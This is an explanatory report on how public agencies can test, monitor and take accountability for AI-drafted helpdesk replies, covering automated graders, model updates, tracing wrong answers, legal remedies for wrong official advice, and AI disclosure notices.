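The same grader could still save an expert a lot of work, since checking only the 196 or so flagged replies would find most of the wrong ones in a fifth of the time. The expert would also have to check a random sample of the replies it passed to find out what it misses. That sample matters most when guidance changes, because a grader that uses the same outdated briefing pack as the drafting tool will approve the tool's outdated answers.

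A grader's task should be as narrow as possible. Vals AI gave its grader the experts' criteria for each question, so grading didn't require knowledge of SNAP rules. Gosciak and colleagues used GPT-4o only to match written answers to multiple-choice options, and a researcher checked every match and made only minor corrections. Simpler automatic scores can be misleading. In one study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, doctors preferred GPT-4's replies, but a program that measured similarity to doctors' real replies gave GPT-3.5 the highest score.

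The Government Digital Service scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand for its website pilot, though it also uses automated tools. A department could start by having its own experts mark a few hundred replies, then measure how often an automated grader agrees with them. It could repeat the comparison whenever the grader or the drafting tool changes.

### When a rule or a model changes

When a rule changes, the department has to update the test questions as well as the knowledge base, or the test will mark correct new answers as wrong. For example, a July 2025 federal law ended SNAP eligibility for many immigrant groups, including refugees, so parts of the SNAP benchmark may already need revision. If each test question links to the guidance it depends on, staff can quickly find the affected questions. They should then run those questions and confirm that the old answer no longer appears.

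Old information left in use can lead to wrong answers. For example, Canada's tax chatbot directed people to obsolete forms and wrongly told them they could still change their bank details by phone, according to Western Standard's *CRA chatbot gave wrong answers 10% of the time*.

Each new model also needs to be tested, even if its supplier describes it as better. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6% on Vals AI's SNAP benchmark, about six points below the older Claude Opus 5. GOV.UK Chat is designed to let its team switch to new models as they appear, which makes repeated testing more necessary.

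When comparing an old model with a new one, the department should check which answers changed as well as the overall score. If the old model gets 450 out of 500 questions right and the new one gets 460, accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%. But the new model may have corrected 30 answers and got 20 wrong that the old one got right. An expert should read those 20 before the department switches models, because staff may have learned to trust the tool on those subjects. The department should also test staff with a new set of planted errors, since people who know one model's typical mistakes may not recognise another's.

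### Finding the people who received a wrong answer

In one case the Canadian auditors examined, the agency's reviewer found that a taxpayer had received wrong information by phone. The review improved the agency's statistics, but nobody contacted the taxpayer to correct the error.

A single error in a random sample usually means there are many more. If reviewers check 1,500 of 800,000 replies, each reply in the sample represents about 533. When they find a wrong deadline, the department should search all its replies for the same mistake. To do this, it needs to store the draft, the final reply, the passages the tool used, and the versions of the model and the guidance. For phone calls, it also needs the recording or the agent's note.

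If a reviewer finds that the school admissions tool has been quoting last year's proof-of-address deadline, 28 February, instead of 31 March, staff can pull up every reply that drew on the old passage and exclude those in which the agent corrected the date. They should first contact families whose deadline hasn't passed, because a correction can still help them. The message should give the right date and tell the family what to do now.

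Searching by passage won't find every wrong reply. If the tool left out an exception, the passage it used may have been correct, so staff would have to search by subject and read the replies. An AI grader may be useful here, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. The department also has to decide how long to keep the records. A month is too short for a benefit where a mistake may show up years later as a debt.

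### When to switch suggestions off

Conditions for switching a tool off are easier to agree on before launch than during an incident, when managers may be reluctant to lose the time it saves. Some conditions don't require statistics. Agents should work without suggestions on the affected subjects if a rule has changed but the knowledge base hasn't, if a supplier has replaced the model and nobody has tested the new one, or if reviewers have traced a serious error to a source that is still in use.

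To detect gradual changes, the department needs an error threshold that is seldom reached by chance. If it checks 300 replies a month and normally finds errors in 2%, it should expect about six replies with errors. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in about one month out of 50, so 12 is a reasonable threshold for suspending suggestions and investigating. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. A sharp fall in the share of planted errors caught should also prompt an investigation, although with only 50 planted errors, a drop of ten percentage points may be due to chance.

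Switching off suggestions for one subject is usually better than switching off the whole tool. Without suggestions, staff answer unaided, and the Canadian test calls show how poor those answers can be. If staff are right 60% of the time on a subject without the tool and 75% with it, removing it would produce more wrong answers, even though 75% is far too low. In that case, it is better to send every draft on the subject to a supervisor until someone has fixed the source.

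A named person should have the authority to suspend suggestions immediately, including outside office hours if the helpdesk is open then. Agents need a quick way to report a bad draft to that person. Before turning suggestions back on, the department should rerun the test questions on the subject of the bad draft, including some that the people who fixed the problem have never seen.

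## Who answers for wrong advice, and what the public is told

A department that checks its replies carefully will still find some errors only after people have acted on them. The person who asked then often bears the loss, even if the official answered in good faith.

### A retired welder and an outdated form

The best-known American example is the Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. Until 1982, he would have lost the pension only after earning at least 80% of his old job's current pay two years in a row. Congress then reduced the period to one year.

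In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist explained the old two-year rule and gave him a form from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the pension scheme. The form had been correct when OPM wrote it in 1981. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, went over the limit and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

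He argued that the government should have to honour what its staff had told him. Lawyers call this estoppel, a principle that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. An appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised the payment by law, and it had not done so for a pension for someone over the limit. The majority also feared that if agencies had to pay for their mistakes, they would give less advice, which would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

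Justice Stevens agreed with the result but not with the majority's reasoning. He argued that Congress had already set aside money for the pension programme, so the dispute was only about how to run it. The majority did not decide whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government when no payment from the Treasury is at stake.

Richmond could not rely on the law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongdoing, because that law excludes claims of misrepresentation. Congress can create remedies for particular programmes, as it did for Social Security in 1989. If someone failed to apply because an official misinformed them, the agency can treat them as having applied on the date of the mistake, or on the date they became eligible, if later. This helps only people who were entitled to the money. OPM has since cited the Richmond case in refusing an annual leave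 claim from an employee who had relied on mistaken official advice.

A drafting tool that searched the 1981 form would probably have given Richmond the same wrong answer. Getting the answer from software would not have affected his claim, because the court based its decision on what Congress had authorised.

### California's protection for written advice

California gives some taxpayers more protection. The state's tax department, CDTFA, may cancel sales or use tax, plus penalties and interest, if someone failed to pay because they reasonably relied on its written advice (*Excusable delay; reliance on advice*, 2026).

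Suppose a caterer emails the department to ask whether she has to charge tax on equipment hire, and an agent wrongly replies that she doesn't. She may get relief if she gave her name, fully described the transaction and did not collect the tax from her customers. She must also send the department copies of both messages and a statement of the facts under penalty of perjury. The protection ends if the department corrects its advice in writing, or if a change in the law or a court ruling makes the advice invalid. Another caterer who relied on the same email would get no relief.

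Even if she meets every condition, the statute provides only that she "may be relieved" of the tax. The department's booklet on taxpayers' rights, which Hollingsworth quotes, describes such people more definitely as "excused from paying".

If the caterer had phoned instead, she would have had no protection under this rule. CDTFA's *Audit Manual* (2026) excludes phone advice even if staff later record in writing that they gave the wrong answer. Email replies may qualify for protection. Supervisors must review all letters about sales and use tax questions before they go out, and another team then checks replies that confirm no tax is due.

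Website errors aren't covered either. CalTax reports that a taxpayer relied on an outdated tax exemption rate on the department's website. The department admitted it had failed to update part of the site, but the state's Office of Tax Appeals ruled that the law provides no relief for this. If an AI assistant took the old rate from the website and an agent read it out over the phone, the caller would be no better off.

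It therefore matters which channels California's AI assistant serves, and the department's statements conflict. In May 2025 CDTFA announced that staff would use its suggestions for calls, live chat and emails. In August the department told Hollingsworth that agents would pass on the information verbally and taxpayers would not receive it in writing. The May statement may describe the full plan and the August one the first stage. Bloomberg Tax had reported in April that the tool would support phone calls and live chat, while Government Technology later described its use on calls. Chat replies are written, so the August statement can't be true of any chat in which an agent sends the tool's wording.

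Taxpayers bear the cost of the tool's mistakes if staff use it only on the phone, but if staff use it for email, the state may have to give up tax when a draft is wrong. The position for chat is less clear, because the manual's guidance on written advice mentions letters and emails but not chat. A short chat question may also leave out facts that the law requires. A taxpayer's safest course is to follow CDTFA's leaflet, *Get it in Writing*, and send the question by email or letter, but most people who contact the call centre do so by phone.

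Taxpayers who have already acted on wrong phone advice can ask the department's Taxpayers' Rights Advocate for an independent review. Pete Sepp of the National Taxpayers Union doubts that many people will know to do this. CDTFA also tells taxpayers that they can sue the state if they are harmed because an employee disregarded its published procedures. A wrong answer alone may not be grounds to sue.

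### Complaints and appeals in Britain

In Britain, someone who has lost money because of wrong advice may need to make both an appeal and a complaint. An appeal challenges a decision, such as a refusal of benefit. The tribunal applies the law to the claimant's circumstances, so wrong advice from a helpdesk doesn't usually create a right to money. A complaint is about how the public body behaved, and can lead to an apology or compensation even if the decision was correct. Making a complaint doesn't extend the deadline for an appeal. For most benefits, an appeal begins with a request for reconsideration, which is due within one month.

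A complaint about a government department goes first to the department. For benefits, the next step is the Independent Case Examiner, who reviews complaints about the Department for Work and Pensions. After that, an MP can refer the case to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. The person normally has to contact the MP within a year of learning about the problem. People in England can take complaints about councils directly to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own ombudsmen for local services.

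Ombudsmen look for maladministration, which can include misleading advice or failure to correct a known error. They can recommend that the public body put the person back in the position they would have been in without the maladministration, but usually cannot force it to pay. In 2024 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had failed to tell women promptly about the rise in their state pension age, and recommended compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 each. The government apologised for the delay but refused to pay.

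### When the law requires a person

Neither the EU nor the UK has a general rule that a person must approve every official answer. The main data protection safeguards apply to decisions about individuals. An official who refuses a housing claim makes a decision with legal effects, while an agent who explains which documents the claim needs is giving information.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An official's signature doesn't necessarily exempt a decision from this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits tool's label of "ineligible"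 could count as an automated decision if officials almost always follow it.

The UK relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Public bodies can now automate significant decisions in more cases, though stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. If such a decision involved no "meaningful human involvement", they must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. An official who approves whatever appears on the screen is unlikely to count as meaningfully involved.

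The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. A system is high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A tool that only helps staff explain the rules would normally not be high-risk. It probably would be if staff entered a claimant's age, income and disability, and the agency used the tool's output to assess the claim. Some preparatory tasks that don't materially influence the decision are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. An agency that buys a general drafting tool and starts using it to assess claims may also take on the legal duties of a supplier.

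For a high-risk system, the agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must help them stay alert to automation bias and let them reject its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

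The Act's disclosure rules have applied since August 2026. People who use a public chatbot must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. An agency must also disclose AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. An email to one person is not normally a publication, so EU helpdesks don't usually have to put an AI notice on a reply that an agent has checked. Suppliers must mark generated text so that software can detect it, but readers won't see this mark. Suppliers have extra time to do this for systems already on the market. The Act doesn't generally apply to British departments that answer people in Britain.

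### Who is responsible inside the agency

The Navy specialist, the Navy and OPM could each have prevented Richmond's loss, but none of them bore it. The specialist could have checked that the rule was current, the Navy could have sent pension questions to OPM, and OPM could have withdrawn its 1981 form.

When an AI-drafted reply is wrong, the agent who approved it is the easiest person to blame because the software records her approval. But it is fair to hold her responsible only for what she had the time, information and authority to check. If the guidance was out of date, its owner should answer for the mistake. A supervisor is responsible for a draft that contradicts a rule he could see, but not for a fact the agent never passed on. Senior managers are responsible if they set a target that leaves no time for checking.

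The agency should answer to the public for all of these failures, because a claimant can't know which one occurred and has no contract with the software company. The agency can recover money from the supplier if their contract allows it, for example after the supplier replaces the model without warning, but it should compensate the claimant without waiting for that dispute to end. Hopkins draws on his experience in British policing and investigations to make a similar argument in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*: "A supplier cannot carry a public duty." He wants senior leaders to decide which records AI may help write and how much checking each kind needs.

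Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) requires a department to name the role of the senior person accountable for a tool. This should ideally be someone accountable for how staff use the tool as well as for its technical delivery, so for a helpdesk, the head of the service would be a better choice than the head of software development.

### What the record needs to show

A claimant who says an agent misinformed her needs evidence, and the agency needs to know what went wrong. In the earlier example, a caseworker tells a client that she doesn't have to report a cash gift. The table shows what each part of the record could reveal.

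| Part of the record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The client's original question | Whether she mentioned the gift |
| The sources and their dates | Whether the guidance was wrong or out of date |
| The AI draft | Whether the tool made the mistake |
| The edits | Whether the agent added the mistake or removed a correct warning |
| The approver and time of approval | Who accepted the answer and how long they spent on it |
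| The final answer | What the client received |

An automatic summary of a phone call can't replace the recording because it may contain its own errors. Hopkins warns that a summary can make an uncertain statement sound definite, and that the next person to open the file tends to trust the summary. If a caller said she "might" move in March, a summary that records the move as certain could change which rule seems to apply.

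Hopkins also wants organisations to log serious corrections as near misses. Suppose ten of 100 drafts are wrong and agents correct eight. Then 98% of the replies sent are correct, although only 90% of the drafts were. A manager who sees only the 98% figure might reduce the time for checking, even though checking caught most of the errors.

In the UK and the EU, people can generally ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, which can include emails, call recordings and notes. They are more likely to ask if they know the agency keeps drafts. But good records don't guarantee a remedy. In California, for example, the relief for written advice doesn't cover wrong advice given by phone, even if the call was recorded.

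### What people want to know about AI replies

In July and August 2023, researchers at Thinks Insight & Strategy asked members of the public how they felt about AI-drafted letters from the government. For the Department for Transport's report *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), they held three-hour workshops with 71 people in London, Newport and Glasgow. They also interviewed ten people who had recently responded to a consultation or written to a public body, and nine representatives of transport organisations. These figures add up to 90, but the report gives the total as 91.

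After watching a demonstration of ChatGPT, workshop participants discussed using AI to analyse consultation responses and to draft letters. They were more comfortable with the first use, mainly because they doubted that AI could reply with empathy. Many remembered frustrating chatbots that had misunderstood them. One person in Newport said an AI reply would feel like "just another impersonal letter". A few who had worked in customer service pointed out that staff already sent stock replies, so a faster answer would be an improvement.

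Participants were reassured that a person would check each letter, but some feared that civil servants would come to trust the drafts and stop reading them properly. A smaller number worried that staff who no longer wrote replies would lose the skill to review them. Others thought weak checking was probably already a problem. Many suggested keeping complex or emotional cases away from AI.

The researchers then showed them three possible notices. The most popular said that AI had helped draft the reply "to improve efficiency" and ended with "It has been fully checked by a human." A shorter notice about human review was less popular because it seemed cold. The least popular described the reply as "crafted using AI technology" and didn't mention a person. Some participants wanted no notice because they thought one could make people distrust a correct answer.

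The results show what reassured people in a discussion, but a worried parent might react differently to the notice on a real letter. Public attitudes may also have changed since 2023, as more people have used AI. The notice's wording could still be better, since many participants suspected that "efficiency" really meant job cuts. They cared more about getting a faster reply than about savings for the department.

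### What would make the notice true

"Fully checked" should mean, at the least, that someone free to reject the draft read the original enquiry and the whole reply, and compared each statement that affects money, rights or deadlines with current guidance.

A department can test this on a sample of replies that carry the notice. Software can show whether the approver opened the enquiry and the guidance, and for how long. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word reply takes 75 seconds to read, so someone who approved it in 20 seconds can't have checked it fully. A longer time doesn't prove a careful check, because the approver may have been doing something else. The department should also ask approvers to point to the passages that support a few of the replies, and plant errors to measure how many they catch.

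A careful check can still miss an error. If drafts were as accurate as GOV.UK Chat's answers and reviewers caught errors as often as the doctors in the earlier simulation, about one reply in 15 would be wrong and still carry the notice that someone had checked it. The notice might be true, but many readers would take it to mean that the reply was correct.

A more specific notice would be easier to verify: "AI helped draft this reply. An adviser checked it against our guidance of 3 March." The reply should also explain how to ask for a correction and which facts would change the answer. In the school example, the mother needs to know that the answer depends on whether she is moving to another council's area.

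Software shouldn't add the notice to every reply automatically, because the notice would then appear even when nobody had done the check. On the phone, "fully checked" would rarely be accurate, since agents often start speaking seconds after a suggestion appears. A recorded message could say that staff use AI to find information and that callers can ask for the answer in writing.

Readers also can't tell from a notice about AI whether they can rely on the answer. In California, staff who advise by email that some or all of a transaction is tax-free must state when the taxpayer can rely on the advice and that customers and suppliers cannot. This is more useful to someone who may later face a bill than knowing that software wrote the first draft.

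### Notices and published records

Transparency records can give the public more detail about a tool than a notice can. Britain's central government departments and arm's-length bodies that serve the public must publish them for some AI tools. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends them for the rest of the public sector. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 26 new records from central government bodies over the previous few months, and 10 from devolved administrations and local government.

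The duty to publish a record may not cover every drafting tool. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), it applies to tools that interact directly with the public or have a significant influence on decisions with public effect. A tool that drafts emails for staff doesn't interact directly with the public, and an explanation of the school admissions rules may not influence an official decision, so a department could argue that the tool is exempt. The Department for Education published a record anyway, which is how outsiders know about its briefing packs and approval step.

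A record describes the tool in general, so the mother can't learn from it whether AI drafted her email or who approved it. She would also have to know that the record existed. A notice comes with the reply but has no room for the tool's sources, error rates or owner. A link from the notice to the record would give her both kinds of information, provided the department updates the record when it changes the model or the checking procedure. She would still need the stored draft and the name of the approver's team to understand her own case, and the department could give her these when she questions the answer.
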